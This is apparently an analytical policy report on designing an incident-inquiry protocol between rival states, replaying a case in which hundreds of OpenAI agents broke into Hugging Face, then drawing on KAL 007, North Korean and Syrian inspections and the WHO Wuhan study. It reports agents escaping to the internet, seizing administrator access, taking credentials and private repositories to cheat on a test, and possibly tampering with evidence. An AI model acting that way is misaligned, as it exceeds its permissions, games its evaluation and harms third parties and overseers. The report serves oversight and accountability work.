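By 20 July at the latest, Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. If B had put that name in its alert on 16 July and A had passed it to its developers, the right company might have recognised it within hours. That would have shortened the search by up to four days, and A's first account on 19 July could have been true.

For this to work, B must be able to send an alert without knowing or claiming that A was involved. The alert could read, "An AI agent attacked us using these addresses. Does anyone on your side recognise them?" B could send the same message to other countries. It would reveal a little about what B's defenders can see, but that seems worth accepting.

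The evidence would also have been better preserved. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents probably didn't alter the board in a way that mattered, but they can't rule it out. A copy from 16 July would have removed this doubt, but OpenAI had no reason yet to think the board was evidence. Regular hash commitments would have helped more, because a company makes them whether or not it suspects anything.

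The transcripts that OpenAI supplied had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate those and check their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A joint team would want to match every important action to the victim's own logs, so the protocol should require a timestamp on each transcript entry.

Hugging Face recovered the agents' logs from a third party's server. If that server had been in A, A's government could have accused B's platform of breaking into it. The protocol should let a victim copy an attacker's files from a third party's machine, as long as the victim reports the copying at once, changes nothing and gives the machine's owner a duplicate.

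### Where the rules would have failed

The replay shows a mistake in the trigger. A full joint inquiry requires at least a death or several hours without a critical service. Nobody died in the incident, and neither company reported a long outage. B could therefore have demanded only a written answer and the lowest level of access, even though hundreds of agents had attacked a platform that AI developers around the world use.

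The drafters should also let an incident qualify when an AI agent has taken administrator control of another organisation's live systems and the evidence connects the agent to a machine or company in the other state. B could show the loss of control from its own logs. The connection to A is needed because otherwise any criminal with a capable agent could trigger a joint inquiry.

The access schedule has a similar flaw. After a moderately severe incident, B's experts get to see the whole of one session. That works for a single agent in a hospital, but at Hugging Face about 700 agents shared the work, and one transcript might have shown only an agent doing what other agents had asked. "Session" should therefore cover every agent that exchanged messages with the one that did the damage.

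That would leave B's experts with a great deal to read. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens, they would come to 6.5 billion. The outside investigators could eventually put 400 million tokens a minute through OpenAI's model, enough to read everything in about a quarter of an hour. B's team would have to use an isolated computer in A's reading room. If that computer managed 10,000 tokens a second, one reading would take

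6.5 × 10⁹ / 10⁴ = 650,000 seconds

or about seven and a half days. During their second visit, when they had only about 285 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues ran eight searches over the whole set. Eight searches of all 1,300 would take B's team two months, longer than the time allowed for the preliminary report. The protocol should therefore guarantee a minimum amount of computing power as well as a room.

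Safety filters on commercial models can block the reading of attack logs, which is another reason for two rival governments to settle on an open model in advance. Hugging Face tried commercial models first, but their filters blocked the logs because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly released model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The outside investigators had the same trouble at OpenAI until the company gave them a version without the filters.

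A's government would also have had a new reason to withhold information. The main model was an unreleased prototype, and OpenAI kept some details of how it had trained and used the model out of the outside investigators' report. Even an answer giving only the model's version and settings would have revealed to a rival that one of A's companies had an unreleased model that could break into well-defended systems.

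### How B could have tested A's story

The true explanation would have sounded like a poor excuse. A would have had to tell B that hundreds of AI agents had broken into B's leading AI platform to cheat on a test.

Some of the best evidence for this was in the victim's own records. Hugging Face found, in a timeline quoted by Schneier, that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all with names and files that suggested a link to the test they were taking. A spy would probably have looked further. But according to OpenAI, the agents also downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for other services, and B's intelligence officials would surely have pointed to those.

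B could also have checked whether A was hiding transcripts by adapting the outside investigators' test. The investigators sampled messages that OpenAI had supplied. B could instead have sampled actions from its own platform's log, which A couldn't tamper with, and asked A to find each one in a transcript.

An honest developer wouldn't find them all. Suppose that about 10% of the actions are missing for innocent reasons, such as machine resets, which is roughly the share the outside investigators estimated for the message board. If A also hid a tenth of the rest, the missing share would rise to

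1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

In a sample of 100 actions, B would expect about 10 gaps from an honest developer and 19 from a dishonest one, but chance could obscure the difference. In a sample of 400, it would expect about 40 and 76. Chance normally moves these figures by only six to eight, so B could distinguish an honest developer from a dishonest one quite reliably. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, enough to draw a sample of 400.

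This test would not show who had ordered the run. If A's intelligence service had asked the developer to aim its test at the platform, the request could be in an email that no agent saw. The panel could show that the agents had received ordinary test instructions and that nobody appeared to steer them afterwards, but B would have to decide how much that proved.

### How the deadlines compare

The protocol looks slow beside what the two companies did. Outside investigators arrived at OpenAI on day 13, and two substantial reports were public by day 41, four days before the joint teams' preliminary report would have been due. The joint teams would still have been writing their draft in early December 2026. If the developer and the victim are both willing to move faster, the leads should be free to shorten any deadline by agreement.

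The deadlines would help rivals most if A's company preferred to say nothing. Hugging Face's report to law enforcement suggests that B's police would have an open criminal case, and the developer's lawyers would probably advise silence. A would still owe B an account on 19 July and a written answer on 26 July.

The longest delay came before any of these dates, between 8 July, when the agents reached the public internet, and 20 July, when OpenAI linked them to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Earlier detection at the developer would have helped more than any deadline between governments, and might have prevented the break-in.

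The preliminary report, due on 30 August, could have restarted the quarrel. To answer the standard question about which safeguards were on and whether any detected the intrusion, the team would have had to report that OpenAI had switched some off for the test, that its monitoring had raised alarms on 27 June and 5 July, and that the tests had resumed on 7 July. The protocol would keep the word "negligent" out of the findings, but B's newspapers would use it anyway.

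## Which promises would be kept

In the replay of the Hugging Face break-in, state A's government had no part in the attack but would still have wanted to hide an unreleased model. A guilty government would have more to hide, but the two might look much the same from outside. State B therefore learns most from a broken promise if an innocent government would nearly always have kept it.

### Why silence ought to give a guilty state away

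Economists have studied a similar problem in markets where the seller knows how good a product is and the buyer doesn't. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, sellers will voluntarily reveal everything they know. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains why. The seller with the best news discloses it, so buyers assume that the silent sellers have something worse. The seller with the next best news then has to disclose it too, and so on.

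In the hospital case, suppose A's evidence could show that its share of the blame is anywhere from 0 (none) to 100 (it ordered the break-in), with every score equally likely. If A says nothing, B at first assumes the average, 50. Any government with a true score below 50 would then do better to disclose its evidence. B knows this, so it takes silence to mean a score between 50 and 100, or 75 on average. Now governments with scores between 50 and 75 would also do better to disclose, which raises the average for the silent ones to 87.5. This continues until only a government with the worst possible score has no reason to disclose. B could then treat a refusal to provide evidence as a sign that the evidence is damaging, which lawyers call an adverse inference.

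*Disclosure models* (Jiang, 2025) gives two conditions on which the argument depends. The audience must know that the other party has the information, and the act of disclosing it must not itself disadvantage that party. The audience must also be able to check what it receives, or a guilty party could disclose forged evidence in its favor.

Neither of Jiang's conditions holds well after an AI incident. Opening the files could reveal trade secrets of A's company, so A might stay silent even if it were innocent. B also can't be sure that A has a transcript, because the company may never have kept one. Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, points out that a party that might have nothing to disclose can partly conceal bad news by staying silent, because others may believe it really has nothing.

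### How much a refusal should count

Some invented numbers show how much the innocent refusals matter. Suppose B starts with a 30% suspicion that A's government sent the agent. In a hundred such incidents, A would be guilty in 30 and innocent in 70. If guilty governments refuse access 90% of the time, they refuse in 27 cases. If innocent governments refuse 60% of the time to protect their companies' secrets, they refuse in 42. The chance that a government that refuses is guilty is then

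27 / (27 + 42) ≈ 39%

B's suspicion has risen by only nine points, which is a poor basis for sanctions and a worse one for retaliation.

Now suppose that safer access, with supervised rooms and other customers' data hidden, cuts innocent refusals to 10%, or seven cases. The chance becomes

27 / (27 + 7) ≈ 79%

The guilty governments behave as before, but their refusals now reveal their guilt. B's suspicion would stay at 30% if its negotiators, wanting as much access as possible, made a demand so broad that innocent governments refused it as often as guilty ones.

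An innocent A also gains. With the riskier access, 28 innocent governments and three guilty ones cooperate, so agreeing to an inspection lowers B's suspicion to about 10% before anyone reads a log. With the safer access, 63 innocent governments cooperate, and agreeing lowers it to below 5%.

The drafters could make access too safe, though. Guilty governments might refuse only half the time if the inspection were so narrow that they expected to pass it. Fifteen of them would then cooperate alongside the 63 innocent ones, so B's suspicion of a government that cooperated would still be 19%. Managed access should therefore never let the host hide the answers to the standard questions.

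Nobody knows the real refusal rates. Once a flat refusal looked damning, guilty governments would be more likely to stall, or to hand over most of a log and say the rest was lost. B should therefore treat a deadline missed without a specific reason as a refusal.

### The flight recorders that Moscow kept

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed over Soviet territory on its way to Seoul, killing all 269 people aboard. In *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)*, a review of the Soviet files, Martynov (1992) quotes Moscow's orders to its delegates at the aviation agency ICAO. The delegates were to reject any investigation by the agency, even of technical matters, and promise it the results of a Soviet investigation. Politburo minutes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive record the head of the KGB saying that ICAO had no right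 to discuss the incident at all.

Soviet divers found the wreckage in mid-October, according to *Closing the File on Flight 007* (Sayle, 1993). In November, ICAO's secretary general spent a week in the Soviet Union. His hosts told him they couldn't finish their inquiry because they lacked information from the United States, Japan, South Korea and ICAO itself. The Soviets almost certainly had the airliner's flight recorders by then. On 18 November, the day after his visit ended, Soviet experts reported to the country's leader, Yuri Andropov, on what the recorders contained. They had found no "outright proof" of a spying mission and advised keeping the recorders secret.

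Part of the trouble was that Andropov had already announced in September that the guilt of the flight's American organisers was proven. The recorders showed a tired crew following the wrong heading. If Moscow had said at the start that it didn't know why the airliner was there, it would have had less to lose by releasing the recordings, though it would still have had to answer for shooting down a passenger plane. This is another reason to let A's first account of an AI incident be provisional.

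Not every government took Moscow's silence as proof of guilt. ICAO's council condemned the use of force by 20 votes to two in March 1984, with nine abstentions. But according to the Soviet delegation's own record, which may flatter it, the council's president said the delegation had persuaded many developing countries that its spying story had some foundation. Britain, Japan and other countries suspended air links, but only for two weeks to two months.

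Jiang's condition about known information helps explain why Moscow got away with so much. Outsiders didn't know that it had the recorders, so it could act as if it had nothing to disclose. Sayle retells an investigation by the Soviet newspaper *Izvestiya*, one of whose sources said the Soviet side dropped a decoy recorder with a false sound beacon into the sea to mislead American searchers. After the hospital break-in, A could similarly say that its company had kept no transcript. Hourly hash deposits would make that denial much harder, because B would know that somebody had held a log for that hour.

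The recorders came to light only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin to Seoul* (1992) reported that President Boris Yeltsin apologised for the attack and handed them over in Seoul in November 1992. South Korea received the casings and a copy of the cockpit voice tape, and Russia gave the original tapes to ICAO on 8 January 1993. The ICAO council had reopened the inquiry in December 1992, after a nine-year suspension, and the investigators' report came out about six months later, in June 1993.

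The tapes had survived in the archives of Soviet military intelligence. A government that won't show its evidence may still keep it for its own use, so promises to preserve records are probably more reliable than promises to hand them over. But a witness told *Izvestiya* that men with military haircuts had destroyed passengers' belongings that people had found and turned in.

### The two sites North Korea called secret

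Ten years later, North Korea refused openly. IAEA inspectors had compared the country's declaration with their own analysis, and the mismatch suggested that it had undeclared plutonium, according to the agency. On 9 February 1993, the agency requested more information and access to two sites where it believed there was nuclear waste. The government was willing to keep discussing the inconsistencies but would not let inspectors into the sites, the IAEA reported that year. The Independent quoted a North Korean diplomat who said the sites were secret and warned that his country could tear up the inspection agreement.

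On 12 March, North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from having nuclear weapons. The agency's board found the country in non-compliance on 1 April and referred the matter to the UN Security Council. WISE International records that North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect.

North Korea couldn't pretend to have nothing to show, because everyone knew where the sites were. Its refusal also looked worse because the inspectors had measurements of their own. Suppose B's network logs have already raised its suspicion of A to 70%. Even if innocent governments refuse 60% of the time, a refusal now raises it to

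63 / (63 + 18) ≈ 78%

That is almost what safer access achieved from a starting point of 30%. B can therefore make a refusal more damaging to A by keeping better logs in its own hospitals, without negotiating anything.

However, the finding against North Korea didn't get inspectors into the sites. A government willing to look guilty can withhold its evidence, and under this treaty it could also threaten to leave. An AI protocol should make leaving less attractive by letting A refuse one request while its other duties continue. B would lose the transcript but still get alerts and hash deposits. Withdrawal should also require several months' notice and keep A's duties in place for any incident B has already reported.

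### The inspection nobody has asked for

The challenge inspection is the strongest power in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no member requested one between the convention's entry into force in 1997 and July 2025. This is according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the convention.

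Members have had occasions to request a challenge inspection. In April 2018, a gas attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people. The United States and its allies bombed Syrian government targets without first requesting one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) examines that choice. Members have instead asked the OPCW for missions designed for each case, in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

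The current test is Sudan, whose army is accused of using chlorine and other chemical weapons in the civil war. *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan* (Matiashe, 2026) reports that the OPCW's Executive Council is examining the allegations. Sudan has presumably been a member of the council during the examination, since other African states take over its seat only in May 2027. On 23 November 2026, the OPCW's director-general said that some members had asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX and that the organisation had offered technical help with an investigation, according to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. There is no sign so far that anyone has requested a challenge inspection.

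An accuser has several reasons not to request a challenge inspection. It may have to reveal how it knows where to look. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim to be innocent, even if it moved the evidence beforehand. The accused can also demand an inspection in return. The possibility of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, but the attacks in Syria show that it didn't deter the worst ones.

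B would have much the same reasons not to demand the deepest level of access to A's models. The drafters should include that level in case of a disaster, but they shouldn't give up much to get it. The superintelligence treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted relies partly on challenge inspections, which governments have avoided demanding for almost three decades. Governments do make requests for clarification, which are milder.

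### From the most to the least credible promise

A government is most likely to keep a promise if it has to act on it before it knows what the evidence shows, if keeping it would do the government little harm when it is innocent, and if the other side would notice a breach. The ranking below applies those tests to the hospital case. "Supervised queries" covers both reading the session's log and rerunning the model while A's staff watch.

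| Rank | Commitment | Cost to an innocent A | What a guilty A would probably do | Would B notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine hash deposits | Almost none | Keep depositing, since a fingerprint reveals nothing | Yes, within the hour |
| 2 | Alerts and replies | Some embarrassment | Reply on time with a denial | Yes, if A doesn't reply, but not if A never reports its own agent |
| 3 | Preservation | Storage and some privacy risk | Keep most files and lose the worst one | Only on asking for the file |
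| 4 | Supervised queries | Staff time and some trade secrets | Allow the reruns and stall over the log | Yes |
| 5 | Compute records | Customers' identities | Withhold the record that identifies the account | Partly, if another company has a matching record |
| 6 | White-box access | Its company's most valuable secrets | Refuse | Yes, but an innocent A might refuse too |
| 7 | Interviews | Staff time and legal risk | Send witnesses who have rehearsed their answers | Rarely |

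Hash deposits rank as the promise most likely to be kept only if the companies already make them every hour. A promise to start after an incident would rank much lower.

Whether a state sends an alert depends on its role in the incident. B will report an attack on its own hospital because it wants help. A government whose company has just lost control of an agent may prefer to wait and see whether anyone notices, and the protocol can't do much about that in the first few hours.

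The most credible promises are not the most useful. B can't learn from a deposit why the agent was in the hospital. A guilty A could safely agree to reruns, since they show how a model tends to behave, not who gave the order. The account records might identify that person, so a guilty A would fight hardest over them. B should therefore focus on making narrow requests for account and job records easy for an innocent A to grant.

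Interviews rank low here, although Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective and note their strong precedents. They have in mind large AI projects with many employees, any of whom might talk. Perhaps only three people know why somebody rented the hospital agent's account, and if they work for A's intelligence service, A's government will decide what they say. The Soviet divers who recovered the recorders received secret commendations and about 200 roubles each. They told *Izvestiya* what they had found seven years later, and three of them met ICAO's investigators in 1993. Interviews can therefore provide very good evidence once witnesses no longer fear their government, but a protocol can't set a date for that. Interviews would also work better if A were innocent, because the developer's engineers could then explain an odd log entry in five minutes.

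### When the company says no

A government can sincerely promise access and still fail to provide it. The United States accepted challenge inspections when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its rules cover "any facility or location", in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*. But a site's owner may withhold consent. Under the rules in the 2011 Code of Federal Regulations, the bureau would then help the Department of Justice seek a criminal warrant. A company would keep the right to refuse even if it had signed an inspection agreement for its facility.

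That procedure rests on a ratified treaty and an act of Congress. An AI protocol without a similar law would leave Washington to ask its companies nicely. Suppose an innocent A's government is willing to grant access 90% of the time and its company agrees 70% of the time. B would then get access in

0.9 × 0.7 = 63%

of the cases in which A is innocent. Innocent refusals would be at 37%, and a refusal would raise B's suspicion from 30% to only about 51%. If a court order raised the company's compliance to 98%, innocent refusals would fall to about 12% and a refusal would raise suspicion to about 77%. A domestic law could thus do nearly as much for the protocol as a better reading room.

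Courts take time, and a judge might refuse the order. The protocol should therefore require A's government to apply for one within two days of a company's refusal and to send B proof of the application. B could then tell whether the company was resisting on its own or A's government was using it as an excuse.

The excuse would be less convincing from Beijing, because the Cyberspace Administration has strong powers over Chinese companies and foreigners tend to assume it can use those powers at will. That assumption may be unfair in a particular case, since a company might resist quietly or a local official might protect it. But American officials would probably treat the company's refusal as the government's own. China could reduce this risk by showing the United States the order it had given the company.

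### When silence is a habit

Companies in the two countries also differ in how much they usually disclose. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 American and Chinese AI companies and found that 60% of the American ones and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on novel risks from their products. A gap that wide is probably real, even though the review is part of a campaign to keep the United States ahead in AI. But a company can publish a great deal about general risks and still disclose nothing about a particular incident.

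Under the disclosure argument, an observer learns nothing from the silence of a company that never publishes anything. If innocent and guilty companies are equally likely to stay silent, an observer who saw a 30% chance of guilt before the silence should still see a 30% chance after it. Silence from an American company that normally reports its problems would be much more suspicious. The more open side would therefore look worse whenever it withheld something, which gives its companies a reason to become less open.

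The "reputation for reticence" in Grubb's title is useful because a company that also keeps quiet about good news can more easily hide bad news later. Chinese companies may not be doing this deliberately. They may publish little because their regulator prefers private reports or because foreign researchers can already download many of their models. But American investigators would have the same difficulty interpreting their silence.

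Requiring regular, small disclosures would weaken the habit on both sides. Each developer could complete the same one-page form every month, stating how many agents it had found outside their permitted systems, how many cases it had closed, and which logs it was missing. A developer with nothing to report would have to write "none" rather than leave the form blank. Developers could still lie, but a later log could contradict their written answers.

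### What practice would add

Governments neglect even easy promises if nobody tests them. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its 193 members to make practical arrangements for inspectors in advance. At the end of May 2025, by the OPCW's count, 51 members had not said where inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had provided no information about the radio frequencies inspectors could use. A quarter had not arranged visas on the required terms. Officials had more urgent things to do, and no inspection had ever exposed the gaps. Hardly any of this neglect can be due to governments having something to hide.

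The organisation trains its inspectors. In the year to mid-2025, it held a workshop on challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use, taught interviewing through role play, and had 13 inspectors practise sampling and chain of custody around live chemical agents in Slovakia. Such training can keep its staff ready to deploy, but they still depend on member states to issue their visas, which the organisation can't compel.

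Rehearsals also tend to favour inspections over the consultations that precede them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty asks members, whenever possible, to try to clear up a suspicious event among themselves before requesting an on-site inspection. Its inspection teams have held exercises, but its procedure for consultation and clarification has received far less attention, according to Open Nuclear Network (2024). An AI protocol would depend even more on consultation, which should resolve most incidents. The annual rehearsal should therefore begin with an alert at an inconvenient hour and require a real company to find a real log entry before anyone travels to a site.

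Small monthly exchanges between rehearsals would also help. B could choose a past hour at random and ask one of A's companies for a harmless entry from that hour's log, with the short proof that it matches the deposited fingerprint. A would do the same with B's companies. The responses would show whether the log still exists and whether the company's lawyers know how to approve releasing an entry.

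These requests would also begin to replace the invented refusal rates with real ones. If A's companies answered 30 in a row, the rule of thumb used for the reruns (three divided by 30) would put their usual refusal rate below about 10%. In the earlier example, a refusal raised suspicion to 79% when the usual rate was 10%. The true rate after a serious incident would be higher, because a harmless entry is easier to release than a customer's transcript. B should allow for that, perhaps by asking for slightly more sensitive entries over time.

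B would learn little from A's good conduct in these exchanges about what A would do if it were guilty, since a government planning to hide something important has good reason to answer the easy requests. B would still learn how A's companies behave when they have nothing to hide, which it needs to know to interpret a refusal. The drafters could also avoid the problem of the missing visas and radio frequencies by having the protocol take effect only after both governments have issued the travel permissions, named the contact points and completed one exchange of log entries.

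## Whether findings can be kept apart from diplomacy

A government may obstruct an inquiry even if the records contain nothing that embarrasses it. Suppose B's experts are in their second month at the developer's offices when B expels some of A's diplomats. A could respond by sending the experts home, though the hospital has nothing to do with the diplomats. This is diplomatic linkage, which means making cooperation on one matter depend on concessions or conduct in another. It could affect an inquiry in four ways:

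- Suspension: a government stops the inquiry because of a quarrel about something else.
- Trading: a government offers to drop or soften a finding in return for a concession, such as a lower tariff.
- Selective leaking: a government gives the press the passages that embarrass the other side and keeps back the rest.
- Penalties: a government ties sanctions to a particular result, which gives the other side a reason to prevent that result.

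Inquiries into chemical attacks in Syria and the origins of COVID-19 ran into several of these problems. In both cases, the inquiry's written rules affected how much harm the problems did.

### Three inquiries in Syria

The OPCW announced a Fact-Finding Mission for Syria in April 2014. Its inspectors determine whether anyone has used toxic chemicals as weapons there, but according to the OPCW their mandate doesn't include identifying who was responsible. Syria accepted the mission, and the terms that the OPCW (2015) published gave inspectors broad access on paper. They could visit any area that an alleged attack might have affected, as well as hospitals and refugee camps. Syria had to preserve the sites as far as possible and would get part of each environmental sample.

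However, both sides had to agree on the dates of the visits. In December 2014, Syria itself sent the OPCW information about alleged chlorine attacks. Almost twelve weeks later, the organisation was still waiting for Syria to confirm when a team could come to Damascus. A government can delay an inquiry for a long time this way without refusing it.

The mission established with high confidence that somebody had repeatedly used chlorine as a weapon, but nobody had the job of finding out who. In August 2015, Russia and the United States both supported creating the Joint Investigative Mechanism to do that. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2235* (2015) gave it one year, which only the Council could extend. The resolution also repeated the Council's decision to impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and military force, if Syria broke its obligations. A finding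 against Syria could therefore lead to penalties, and Russia, Syria's ally, could end the inquiry by vetoing an extension.

The mechanism blamed Syrian forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Islamic State group for attacks in two other places. On 24 October 2017, Russia vetoed an extension of the mechanism, though 11 of the Council's 15 members voted for it (UN News, 2017). Two days later, the mechanism's report on the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun blamed the Syrian government. *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017) reports that Russia had left open the possibility of changing its position depending on the results.

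Russia vetoed another extension of the mechanism's mandate on 16 November, and the next day it vetoed a Japanese proposal for thirty more days, which twelve members supported. Italy suggested keeping the mechanism's administrative arrangements until the end of December, but Security Council Report (2017) records that the Council took no further action before the mandate expired at midnight.

For the next seven months, the Fact-Finding Mission could confirm attacks, but no international body had a mandate to attribute them. The OPCW's director-general called this a "major gap", according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (2018). In June 2018, the treaty's members voted on a British proposal to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself. It passed by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. The proposal needed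 a two-thirds majority, as al-bab's *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote* (2018) explains, and no member had a veto. In the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the members told the organisation's staff to identify the perpetrators in cases the mechanism had not reached, and the staff formed the Investigation and Identification Team to do so.

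The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) objected that the decision would politicise the organisation and deepen its split. There was some truth in this, because the members couldn't agree on a final document at that autumn's general review of the treaty, partly because of the argument over attribution, according to Sanders-Zakre's *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (2018). But the split existed before the vote, and it didn't stop the new team from working. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah in March 2017, and the OPCW's Executive Council condemned Syria on that basis, according to HSToday.

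| Body | Could it assign blame? | Could one state end it with a veto? | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-Finding Mission (2014) | No | No | Had issued 21 reports by April 2024 |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism (2015) | Yes | Yes | Ended in November 2017 |
| Investigation and Identification Team (2018) | Yes | No | Still publishing findings in 2024 |

The joint mechanism seems to have ended more because of the veto than because it named culprits, since the team created in 2018 also names culprits and has survived. However, three bodies in one war are a small sample.

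Two rivals can't copy the vote of 2018, because each can veto any decision. The best substitute is an inquiry that needs no further decision. Its mandate should last until the final report, like the appointment of the chair. If the Security Council had adopted that rule in 2015, Russia could not have waited to see the Khan Shaykhun report before deciding whether the inquiry should continue. A fixed deadline for admitting inspectors would also have prevented the long wait for a date in Damascus.

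Russia might not have voted for such rules. It supported the mechanism in 2015 knowing that Russia could stop it later. And no wording would have made it safe for inspectors to work during a civil war.

### The joint study in Wuhan

In May 2020, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked it to identify the "zoonotic source" of the COVID-19 virus (WHO, 2021). Zoonotic diseases come from animals, so the request already assumed part of the answer.

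WHO and China then negotiated terms of reference, dated 31 July, for the Chinese part of the study (WHO 2020). In the first phase, experts would review hospital records from before December 2019, interview early patients, test stored blood and map what traders had sold at Wuhan's Huanan market. After seeing the first results, they would design longer studies for the second phase. The study would exclude no hypothesis. Both China and WHO had to approve the final membership of the team, which would visit China "at an appropriate time". The terms included no deadlines, no duty to hand over raw data and no procedure for handling disagreements.

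According to China Daily's *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study of Origins* (2021), thirteen members of the international team landed in Wuhan on 14 January 2021 and spent two weeks in quarantine, holding meetings by video. They then worked in person with their Chinese colleagues for just under two weeks and left on 10 February.

The main dispute was over the records of 174 people who fell ill in December 2019. The international experts asked for "line listings", which show the questions investigators asked each patient and the answers. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team, said they received only a summary (Business Recorder, *China refused to provide WHO team with raw data*). He said such lists were standard in outbreak investigations and typically anonymised.

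Rappler reported that China's foreign ministry later said some data could not be copied or leave the country because it contained personal information. Peter Ben Embarek, the WHO scientist who led the international team, was fairly sympathetic, noting in WHO's *Press briefing by the international team* (2021) that many countries have similar privacy laws and that hundreds of clinics had produced the data. But he also confirmed that the team had had trouble getting raw data in some areas.

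The terms of reference listed tests on stored blood, and the Wuhan Blood Center still had samples from the second half of 2019. Its staff told the team that regulations allowed the samples to be used only in medical disputes or lawsuits, and that the centre had to dispose of them after two years. The two sides had agreed on the study without first making sure that Chinese regulations allowed it.

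On 9 February, the team announced its main results at a press conference. It rated four ways the virus might have reached people:

| Route | Rating |
|---|---|
| Through an intermediate animal | "Likely to very likely" |
| Directly from the original animal host | "Possible to likely" |
| On frozen or chilled food | "Possible" |
| From a laboratory accident | "Extremely unlikely" |

The report came out on 30 March, after governments and newspapers had argued over the ratings for seven weeks without being able to read the evidence. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, then said the team had not assessed the laboratory theory extensively enough, and fourteen governments challenged the report, according to BusinessLIVE's *Fourteen countries challenge WHO report on origins of Covid-19* (2021). Ben Embarek agreed that the team had not audited any laboratory, which he said had not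 been the focus of its work.

Ben Embarek also said in March that both sides had reached every conclusion by consensus, and that they would have printed separate views if they hadn't. He gave Danish television a less favourable account that August. China Digital Times' *WHO Probe Leader Says Chinese Pressure Blocked Research Into Lab Accident Theory* reports him saying that the two sides had argued until 48 hours before the end of the mission about whether to mention the laboratory theory at all, and that his Chinese counterpart finally agreed on condition that the report recommend no specific studies of it. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to media coverage of Peter Embarek comments* (2021) notes his complaint that one Danish article had been mistranslated, so his exact words should be treated with some care. If his account is right, the two sides bargained inside the inquiry,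 trading one passage of the report for another.

In July 2021, WHO proposed a second phase of its study of COVID-19's origins, which included audits of laboratories in the area of the first cases. China rejected the plan, and Zeng Yixin, a vice-minister of health, said he was "rather taken aback" by it (Moritsugu 2021, *China won't accept WHO's second phase plan to study COVID-19 origins*). Chinese officials wanted to look for early cases in other countries instead, and they called for an international inquiry into the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland (Fletcher and Hoecklin 2021, *China Rejects WHO Plan for Next Phase of COVID Origins Investigation*). The White House called China's position "irresponsible and frankly dangerous". By then President Biden had given American intelligence agencies 90 days to produce their own report on the origins.

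In August 2021, the international experts wrote that the process had stalled (Koopmans, Daszak and colleagues, *Origins of SARS-CoV-2*, 2021). Antibodies fade, so later blood tests would reveal less and less about who had caught the virus in 2019 (Axios, *WHO experts*, 2021).

### What better terms could have changed in Wuhan

The dispute over raw data looks like the easiest to prevent. If the terms had let the experts read anonymised line listings in a supervised room in Wuhan, no data would have had to leave China. Chinese officials could still have refused, but they would have needed a better reason than privacy. The terms could also have required China to clear the use of stored blood under its own regulations before the experts arrived, and to stop disposing of samples until the study ended.

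The second phase was harder because the terms left its content open, so China could reject laboratory audits without breaking any promise. A standard list of questions for every outbreak might have covered the viruses held at nearby laboratories and the health records of their staff. Laboratories would then have had to answer these questions routinely, and being asked would have implied much less suspicion.

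With a right to publish separate recommendations, the international experts could have proposed laboratory studies under their own names. They would have had less need for the bargain that Ben Embarek described to win their colleagues' consent. They apparently had this option informally but preferred a united report, which is another reason for an AI protocol to treat separate opinions as routine.

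All of this depends on states agreeing to rules before they know whom the rules will affect. China might have accepted a general rule about laboratories in 2018, when nobody knew where the next outbreak would start, but it would have been very unlikely to accept one in July 2020, when the rule could apply only to Wuhan. With AI, the United States and China are still in a position like that of 2018, since neither knows whose agent will cause the first serious incident between them.

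### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China have had trouble keeping even simple crisis lines open. Elmgren and Koh report that hotline calls went unanswered after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. China left the Defense Telephone Link unused when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States in 2023.

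Some of this silence may have been caution. An official who answers the phone before the leadership has settled on a position can easily say the wrong thing. But China was plainly practising linkage when it cancelled several military dialogues in retaliation for Pelosi's visit. It suspended climate talks as well, although civilians ran those. The United States does this too. Its secretary of state postponed a trip to Beijing because of the balloon.

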